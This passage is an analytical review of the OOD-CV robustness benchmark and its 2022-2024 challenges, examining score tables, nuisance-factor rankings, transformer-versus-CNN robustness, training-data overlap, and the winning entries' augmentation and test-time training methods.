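These losses come from the tables of scores, which are a safer guide than the accompanying text because parts of the text still describe the 2022 results. The text gives the occlusion loss as 15.4 points, but accuracy fell from 83.9% to 58.5%, a loss of 25.4 points. It also names context as the detector's worst condition, but Faster R-CNN lost 30.6 points from occlusion and 13.6 from context. The detection metric had changed too, so these detection losses are not comparable with those from 2022. The main pose estimation scores for the original five nuisances are the same as in 2022.

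Context went from the mildest nuisance to the worst of the original five, while weather went from the worst to the second mildest. The rank correlation between the two columns, excluding occlusion, is −0.7. Chance is unlikely to explain the change in context, because the score fell by 13.6 points and the 2022 score, based on 444 images, has a margin of error of about four points.

The researchers also changed how they trained the network, so the new images may not fully explain the difference. But IID accuracy hardly moved, while the mix of test images changed substantially. Buses went from 4 of 444 context images to 289 of 1,643, and chairs from 17 to 251. "Unusual context" is also a loose category that includes both a boat on a trailer and a boat in a living room. The ranking of nuisances therefore depends heavily on which images the collectors happened to find, and neither version is good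 evidence that, say, weather matters more than context in general.

The division between appearance and geometry held only partly. AugMix again barely helped with shape and pose. This time it did not help with texture, but it added 1.7 points for context and 3.0 for weather.

### Shifts of adjustable strength

One way round the problem is to control how unusual an image is. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, did this with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. For each class and condition they trained a small add-on to the model's weights:

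θ* = θ + s·θₐ,

where θ are the original weights, θₐ is the add-on and s sets its strength. As s rises from 0 to 2.5, the same scene goes from ordinary to, for example, deep snow. The add-on stays off in the early steps of generation, which determine the layout, so the object roughly keeps its shape and position. A classifier's failure point on an image is the smallest s at which it names the wrong class.

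CNS-Bench has 14 shifts: six are kinds of weather or dust, and eight are styles such as cartoon or graffiti. The ranking of classifiers changed with the strength of the shift. For example, one transformer did best on mild versions of the painting style but fell behind on strong ones, which a single fixed test set would not show. All 14 shifts concern appearance, so CNS-Bench can't replace OOD-CV for testing shape and pose.

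Dünkel and colleagues used OOD-CV to compare generated weather with real photographs. They trained a ResNet-50 on the OOD-CV training set and tested it on generated weather images of the benchmark's ten classes. Its accuracy stayed around 95% up to a weather strength of 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0, with the largest drop in fog. On 500 real weather photographs from OOD-CV, its accuracy was 68.4%, lower than at any strength of generated weather.

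They suspect that the real photographs also differ from the training images in other ways, such as image quality, size and partly hidden objects. If so, OOD-CV isolates individual nuisances less well than its makers intended. This is plausible, and Kortylewski worked on both benchmarks. But the generated images may also be easy. Accuracy on barely altered ones was 95%, well above the 85% that ResNet-50 reached on real IID photographs in 2022, although the training was different.

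### Are transformers more robust?

For all three tasks, Zhao and colleagues replaced ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with Swin-T, a transformer of similar size, and ran each experiment five times. Convolutional networks build their features from small neighbourhoods of pixels, while transformers let patches of an image exchange information over longer distances. The differences between the two models were within the margin of error, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that transformers are no more robust to OOD shifts than convolutional networks.

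Zhao and colleagues noted that this contrasts with *Are Transformers More Robust than CNNs?* (2021), by Yutong Bai, Jieru Mei, Yuille and Cihang Xie. Yuille co-wrote both papers. They attributed the disagreement to their use of real photographs and separate nuisances, which they thought revealed more errors.

Later results on the same benchmark make that explanation doubtful, because a gap between the two networks appeared even with real photographs and separate nuisances. Jesslen and colleagues trained the same networks to predict class and pose together. On ordinary PASCAL3D+ images they were almost equally accurate, at 99.3% and 99.4%, but on OOD-CV Swin-T reached 64.2% and ResNet-50 only 51.4%.

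CNS-Bench suggests that training matters more than architecture. Dünkel and colleagues measured how much accuracy a classifier loses across all shift strengths, relative to the loss of AlexNet, an early network. Lower scores are better. A basic vision transformer scored 0.926, and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, scored 0.686. DeiT3, a transformer with a better training recipe, scored 0.610. The two transformers differ more from each other than either does from ConvNeXt. But ConvNeXt did better than DeiT3 after a correction for accuracy on ordinary images.

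In *Robust Onion*, Pathak et al. (2026) studied detectors that search for objects named in free text and found convolutional models less robust to image noise than transformers unless they were fine-tuned. The 2022 finding is best read as a result about two networks trained with one procedure.

### Has the model already seen the test?

OOD-CV defines "unusual" relative to 8,532 training images, but its new photographs came from web searches, so a foundation model may well have trained on similar pictures or the same ones.

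*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of such exposure for drawings, paintings and other renditions. The researchers, who included Brendel, a speaker at the first AROW, took about 200 million images from LAION, a public web collection, and trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, which made up at least 7.9% of the images. They then trained one copy of CLIP on 57 million photographs alone and a second on 57 million images chosen at random. On test sets cleaned of stray photographs, the first copy recognised 17.8% of renditions and the second 39.6%, so much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalize to drawings came from the drawings in its training data.

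The objection is weaker for OOD-CV's nuisances. On the photographic test sets, including some deliberately difficult ones, the copy trained only on photographs did slightly better than the other (39.7% against 37.0%). Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their finding to hold for other kinds of shift, but testing that would require removing, for instance, every image with snow from a web-scale dataset. There is also evidence of real generalization. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), training CLIP on many kinds of images helped it with a kind that the researchers had left out entirely.

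### Newer models

Recent scores on OOD-CV come mostly from small networks. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (Pham, Schiele and colleagues, 2025) compared ten classifiers designed or adapted to explain their decisions, nearly all built on ResNet-50. Accuracy on OOD-CV ranged from 63.1% to 83.6%. The paper's own model, a simplified version of NOVUM with a 3D box for each class, came second with 81.4%. The top classifier had no 3D model and classified images through concepts that a language model had proposed. In a separate test where occluders covered 60–80% of the object, the 3D model led by 54.7% to 40.9%. These results support the 2022 advice to model 3D geometry when much of an object is hidden, but they support it less for OOD-CV as a whole.

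Scores from different papers are hard to compare, though. Jesslen and colleagues reported 51.4% in classification for ResNet-50, far below NOVUM's 85.2%, but in 2022 ResNet-50 had averaged about 74% over the same five nuisances.

Related tests give better evidence about large pretrained models. On CNS-Bench at full strength, a large CLIP model lost 5 points and ResNet-50 lost 18, so scale and broader training data seem to have reduced the problem of unusual appearance considerably. But Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP and DINOv2, another pretrained network, to filter out bad images, which may have removed pictures these two models find hard and so inflated CLIP's lead.

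Detectors still have trouble with changes in context. *Consistency Beyond Contrast* (2026) replaced the backgrounds of test images and found that two detectors that take free text, GLIP-T and FIBER-B, did substantially worse. General-purpose models have also had trouble with OOD images. In *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 93.1 on familiar images but 58.3 and 41.7 on two OOD sets.

Geometry remains a separate problem. *PoseBench* (2026) tests how well the features of pretrained models capture an object's pose, first on clean templates and then on real photographs. DINOv2's score fell by 21% between the two and CLIP's by 30%. DeiT III's fell the most, by 40%, even though this family of transformers had handled CNS-Bench's snow and cartoons better than the convolutional networks in the comparison.

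## How were the OOD-CV challenges scored, and what did the winning entries show?

The 2022 OOD-CV challenge was based on the benchmark and had three tracks: classification, detection and 3D pose estimation. Entrants trained their models on a fixed set of photographs and uploaded the predictions to CodaLab, a website that hosts competitions. From 30 June, they could try out their methods on one set of test images. On 25 September, the organisers opened the final phase with new test images whose labels they kept secret, and entrants had about a week to submit.

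The OOD-CV organisers ranked entries by their average performance on the OOD images. The test covered all six nuisance factors, including occlusion, which the published 2022 benchmark lacked. The rules barred outside training data, and prize winners had to submit their code so the organisers could check this.

### A cap on ordinary accuracy

An entry was valid only if its score on IID test images stayed below a cap. The caps were 91.1% for classification, 79.9 for detection (mAP@50) and 68.7% for pose estimation (within 30 degrees). The organisers trained each baseline model five times and set

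cap = mean IID score + 3 × standard deviation.

If these were the baselines in the benchmark paper, the caps left entrants roughly six or seven points of room above them.

The organisers explained the cap only in general terms, saying they wanted to measure robustness to nuisance factors. Without the cap, an entrant could win with a network that is better at everything. Suppose one network gets 85% of ordinary images and 74% of OOD images right, while a larger one gets 96% and 85%. Both lose 11 points when conditions change, so the larger network is no more robust in this sense, but it would win easily. The cap disqualifies the larger network and pushes entrants to narrow the gap between ordinary and OOD accuracy.

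However, an entrant could also get under the cap by making a model worse on ordinary photographs. The server received only a list of answers, so the owner of the larger network could have replaced some correct answers with wrong ones wherever an image looked ordinary. With 2,133 IID test images, as in the published benchmark, a little over 100 deliberate mistakes would have been enough, and the OOD score would have stayed the same. There is no evidence that anyone did this, and the code check would probably have exposed a winner who had. But the rules did not penalise low IID accuracy, whatever its cause, and this mattered for the winning method.

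The organisers also had to correct the scoring twice. In August, wooks527 (2022), an entrant, pointed out in *Evaluation Metric* that the detection server was averaging over stricter overlap requirements as well as the advertised one. The organisers fixed this and rescored every entry. A day after the final phase opened, they updated the test labels and rescored again, as they explained to mmmmimic (2022) in *The server seems to be acting abnormally*.

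### How the classification winner prepared its model

A team from the research institute of Hikvision, a Chinese maker of security cameras, won the classification track. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2023) described their two-stage method in *1st Place Solution for ECCV 2022 OOD-CV Challenge Image Classification Track*. The first stage prepares the model for unfamiliar conditions in general, and the second adapts it to the test images.

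The team started with SwinV2-B, a transformer already trained on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They used data augmentation to imitate each nuisance factor. A separate network, trained only on class labels, outlined objects so that the team could cut them out of their photographs. They distorted, rotated and recoloured the cut-outs to imitate new shapes, poses and textures. Pasting a car onto an unrelated photograph gave it an unusual context, and pasting an unrelated object onto a photograph of a car hid part of the car. They added rain, snow, fog and sunshine with simple image-processing rules. They also used two standard methods, AutoAugment, which applies combinations of image changes, and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another.

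The table gives accuracy in per cent. Each column up to "ten crops" adds something to the column before it, and the last column shows the winning entry's accuracy on the new images from the final phase.

| Test images | SwinV2-B | + AutoAugment and CutMix | + pasting and weather | + test-time training | + ten crops per image | Final phase, four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 90.90 | 90.94 | 90.80 | 87.10 | 87.10 | 90.68 |
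| Shape | 85.97 | 86.99 | 87.09 | 88.99 | 89.40 | 85.11 |
| Pose | 90.56 | 90.46 | 90.56 | 93.77 | 94.23 | 85.48 |
| Context | 87.67 | 88.73 | 89.26 | 96.30 | 97.18 | 88.28 |
| Texture | 95.25 | 95.77 | 95.25 | 96.81 | 97.35 | 77.50 |
| Occlusion | 83.63 | 86.32 | 91.74 | 93.84 | 94.96 | 97.99 |
| Weather | 92.09 | 92.38 | 93.34 | 95.18 | 95.55 | 87.80 |
| OOD average | 89.19 | 90.11 | 91.21 | 94.15 | 94.78 | 87.03 |

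SwinV2-B scored only 1.7 points lower on OOD images than on ordinary ones before the team had done anything to make it robust. The ResNet-50 in the benchmark paper scored about 11 points lower. The networks differ in design, size and training, and the test images were not quite the same, so the cause of the difference is unclear. But the choice of starting network seems to have narrowed the gap more than all the augmentation the team added later.

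Augmentation raised the OOD average by 2.0 points while IID accuracy barely changed, which is the kind of improvement the cap was meant to reward. Most of the gain came from occlusion, where accuracy rose by 8.1 points. Accuracy on unusual poses and textures did not change, despite the rotated and recoloured cut-outs. For pose, this agrees with the organisers' finding that augmentation helps little with geometry.

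The occlusion result may also overstate how well the method handles real occlusion. If the organisers pasted in the occluders, as they did for the 2023 version of the benchmark, the winners were tested on the same kind of image they had trained on, and photographs of cars behind real boxes might be harder.

### Training on the test images

In the second stage, the team used test-time training, in which the model keeps learning from the unlabelled test images before it is scored. Guo and colleagues treated this as learning from unreliable labels and adapted the DivideMix method.

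1. The trained classifier labels every test image. Some of these labels are wrong.
2. Two copies of the classifier, with different random seeds or settings, train on these labels. The method assumes that images with correct labels have a lower loss. For each image i, a copy uses the loss to estimate wᵢ, the probability that the label is right. Images with wᵢ above 0.8 form a trusted set. (The usual threshold is 0.5, but the team wanted more reliable labels.)
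3. The copies refine the labels in the trusted set. They discard the other labels and guess new ones, with each copy helping to teach the other.
4. They work out labels from lightly altered versions of the images and train on heavily altered ones, blending images from the two sets.
5. Every three passes through the images, the method replaces the starting labels with fresh predictions, so that the networks correct early mistakes instead of memorising them.

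In the first phase, this raised the OOD average from 91.21% to 94.15%, a larger gain than all the augmentation had produced. Accuracy in unusual contexts rose the most, by 7.0 points. But IID accuracy fell from 90.80% to 87.10%. Guo and colleagues attributed the fall to the model adapting to the OOD images, which outnumbered the IID ones in the test set.

Part of the gain is therefore adaptation to these particular images rather than OOD generalization, but the experiment doesn't show how much. One could test this by adapting the model on half of the OOD images and scoring it on the other half. If the improvement carried over, the model would have learned something about the new conditions, not just the individual pictures.

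The loss on ordinary images cost the team nothing in the ranking, but it could cost a user a lot. The model gained 2.94 points on OOD images and lost 3.70 on IID ones. If q is the share of OOD images a user meets, then the adapted model makes fewer mistakes overall only when

2.94q > 3.70(1 − q),

which means q above about 0.56. Most users probably see ordinary images more often than that. (A model that adapted to a more ordinary mix would presumably come out differently.)

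The fall was not inevitable, though. The winning entry in the final phase had an IID accuracy of 90.68%, just under the cap. The four models behind it ranged from 85.40% to 90.88%. Changing only the random seed shifted one model's IID accuracy by almost five points but its OOD average by less than half a point. IID accuracy after test-time training was thus quite unstable, which makes it a poor basis for a strict limit.

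The average OOD accuracy fell from 94.78% in the first phase to 87.03% in the final phase. Much of the drop came from texture, where accuracy fell from 97.35% to 77.50%, while accuracy under occlusion rose. As with the two versions of the benchmark, the hardest nuisance depended on which images the organisers had collected. Guo and colleagues did not report a final-phase score without test-time training, so it is unknown how much that training contributed to the winning result.

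Some of the final score came from extra computation. Running four models on ten crops of each image takes 40 times as much computation as a single pass, and the four models combined scored 0.7 points higher than the best one alone.

The organisers told Zhongqiang.Zhang (2022) and another entrant on the competition forum that they could train on the final test images without labels, but banned training on the first-phase images, even unlabelled. They told vvikash (2022), in *Constraint on phase-1 and phase-2 solutions*, that this ban applied to final-phase entries and that entrants could change their methods between phases.

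Scores changed so much between phases that one entrant, wujiekd (2022), asked in *Questioning the second stage* whether final-phase data had leaked. The organisers replied that they were working on fairness and would contact all participants. There is no public evidence of a leak, and the new test images, together with permission to train on them, may explain the change.

### The detection and pose tracks

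Another Hikvision team, which shared several members with the first, won the detection track. *1st Place Solution for ECCV 2022 OOD-CV Challenge Object Detection Track* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a large convolutional network trained in three stages. In the first phase of the competition, strong augmentation alone raised the OOD score from 74.43 to 83.24. The augmentation again included pasted occluders, as well as simulated fog and snow.

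The team next added ImageNet-1K photographs of the same ten classes. These had class labels but no boxes, so the detector proposed its own boxes and kept only those whose predicted class matched the label. This brought the score to 85.34.

Test-time training followed, with two linked copies of the detector. The "teacher" marks objects on lightly altered test images, and the "student" trains on heavily altered versions of them. After each step the teacher's weights θₜ move slightly towards the student's weights θₛ:

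θₜ ← mθₜ + (1 − m)θₛ, with m close to 1.

The averaging keeps a single bad update from spoiling the labels. In the first phase this added only 0.6 points, but on the harder images of the final phase it added 3.1, from 68.26 to 71.34. Merging the predictions of eight models brought the winning score to 73.89. Wei Zhao and colleagues gave no IID scores, so it is unclear whether adaptation hurt the detector on ordinary photographs.

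The 8.8-point gain from augmentation is hard to reconcile with the finding by the organisers, Bingchen Zhao and colleagues, that strong data augmentation had only marginal effects on OOD images. One explanation is that the winners combined many kinds of alteration and chose them with the nuisance factors in mind. Detectors also had more room to improve than classifiers, because they had done much worse in unusual contexts.

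The detection team argued that test-time training is closer to real use than methods that need the training data and the new images in one place. They described a developer who trains a general model on a server and sends only the model to customers, whose devices then adapt it to new images. This keeps the training data private and avoids having to transfer them.

This is a good argument for a fixed security camera that films in snow for months, since it can collect many images of the new conditions before its accuracy matters much, but a poor one for a self-driving car that has to recognise an overturned lorry the first time it sees one. The adaptation stage also took more than five and a half hours on eight data-centre graphics processors, which few devices have.

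There appears to be no public record of who won the pose estimation track. This is unfortunate because a 3D model such as NeMo had its best chance against augmentation and test-time training in that track.

### Was ImageNet outside data?

Both winning teams used ImageNet-1K, although the rules said that entrants could train only on the data provided. The organisers had made an exception, at least for classification. In a 7 September reply to wooks527 (2022), *Questions related with ImageNet-1K Dataset*, they allowed the ImageNet-1K training set with its class labels, but not its box annotations. No equivalent answer for the detection track seems to be public. The winning detection team used only class labels from ImageNet-1K, which was consistent with the classification answer.

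The exception affects what the scores mean. A bus in the snow, for example, may be missing from OOD-CV's 8,532 training images but present among the more than one million photographs in ImageNet-1K.

Another competition at the same conference had a stricter rule on pretraining. In *NICO Challenge*, Zhang and colleagues barred entrants from starting with pretrained weights and retrained the ten best teams' models to check. They found that ImageNet pretraining considerably biased the test results. The 2022 OOD-CV results are therefore best read as a comparison of ways to improve an ImageNet-pretrained model, and are weaker evidence about how far a model can generalize from the fixed training set alone.

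### The missing 2023 results

The 2023 workshop had "Challenges" in its title, but the challenges' rules, winners and scores do not appear to be public. An undated home page of the OOD-CV workshop lists one competition on the OOD-CV benchmark itself and two on unfamiliar classes (open-set recognition and generalized category discovery). The page may describe the 2023 edition, since it does not mention the UNICORN challenge that ran in 2024.

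### 2024: unfamiliar classes

The 2022 challenges tested only familiar object classes, under unfamiliar conditions. Two of the 2024 challenges used the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which changes the object's class instead. Sagar Vaze and colleagues, including Andrea Vedaldi, an organiser of the first AROW, introduced the benchmark in 2021.

In open-set recognition, a model has to determine whether an image belongs to any class it was trained on. The familiar classes were the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K, and the unfamiliar images came from the much larger ImageNet-21K. Feng, Chao and colleagues (2024), a team from Nanjing University of Science and Technology, finished second and described their entry in *Solution for OOD-CV Workshop SSB Challenge 2024 (Open-Set Recognition Track)*. They did no training of their own. Instead, they changed how they used EVA-CLIP, a model with about a billion parameters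 that its developers had trained on 400 million web images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K.

Their method passes each image through the model four times, once unaltered and three times with small random rotations, crops and changes of colour. The model computes a list of features h for each version, and the method cuts off any that exceed a limit c:

h̄ = min(h, c).

Unfamiliar images sometimes produce a few extremely high features, which can make a model overconfident. The last layer turns the trimmed features into a score fᵢ for each class i. After averaging these scores over the four versions, the method computes

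S = maxᵢ exp(fᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ/T).

S is the model's confidence in its best guess, and T adjusts how sharply the confidence separates the classes. The method treats an image as unfamiliar if S is at or below a threshold. Feng and colleagues chose c and T (1.1) by repeated experiments. If those experiments used the competition's own images, the results somewhat overstate the method's performance.

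| Model | Accuracy on familiar classes | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76 | 75 | 79 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87 | 76 | 66 |
| EVA-CLIP with the full method | 87 | 80 | 61 |

AUROC is the chance, in per cent, that a random familiar image gets a higher S than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing scores 50. FPR95 is the percentage of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. The entry's exact scores were 79.77 for AUROC, which ranked fifth, and 61.44 for FPR95, which ranked second. This runner-up still accepted about three in five unfamiliar images.

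A more accurate classifier was not necessarily much better at this task. Across the eight unmodified models that Feng and colleagues compared, accuracy on familiar classes ranged from 76% to 87%, but AUROC stayed between 73 and 76. FPR95 varied more, and EVA-CLIP clearly had the best result.

The use of EVA-CLIP also shows how far the competition had moved from the fixed training set of 2022. A model trained on 400 million web images has probably seen many of the "unfamiliar" objects. The task is now to decide whether an object belongs to one of the 1,000 listed classes, whether or not the model has seen such objects before.

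In generalized category discovery, the model gets a collection of images, only some of them labeled, and has to sort the rest into classes, including new, unnamed ones. CodaLab's *OOD-CV Workshop SSB Challenge 2024 (Generalized Category Discovery Track)* (2024) lists a development phase from 5 June and a final phase from 20 to 25 August. No winners or scores appear to be public for this track or for UNICORN.

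### Counting unicorns

The UNICORN challenge was for models that answer questions about images. Its name and task probably come from *How Many Unicorns Are in This Image?* (2023), a safety benchmark by Haoqin Tu, Cihang Xie and others, although the only evidence for this is the name and the people involved.

One question in the benchmark is how many unicorns an image contains. Of six models, MiniGPT4 and LLaVA 1.5 answered two, while InstructBLIP, Qwen-VL, CogVLM and GPT-4V answered none. The follow-up question is how many there would be if someone had deleted zero unicorns, which should not change a model's answer. MiniGPT4 changed its answer from two to five. GPT-4V correctly answered that there would still be none, and CogVLM responded that the question was misleading.

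A wrong answer here can come from misreading the image, misunderstanding the question or accepting its premise that there are unicorns to count. The 2022 classification track could not reveal the last two kinds of error, because its models only had to pick one of ten classes.

The challenge also had weaker safeguards against overfitting. CodaLab's *OOD-CV UNICORN Challenge 2024* (2024) lists a single phase, from 15 June to 25 August, in which entrants submitted results on the test set. It had no final phase on new images like the one in 2022, so a team could keep adjusting its method to the same test questions for ten weeks.
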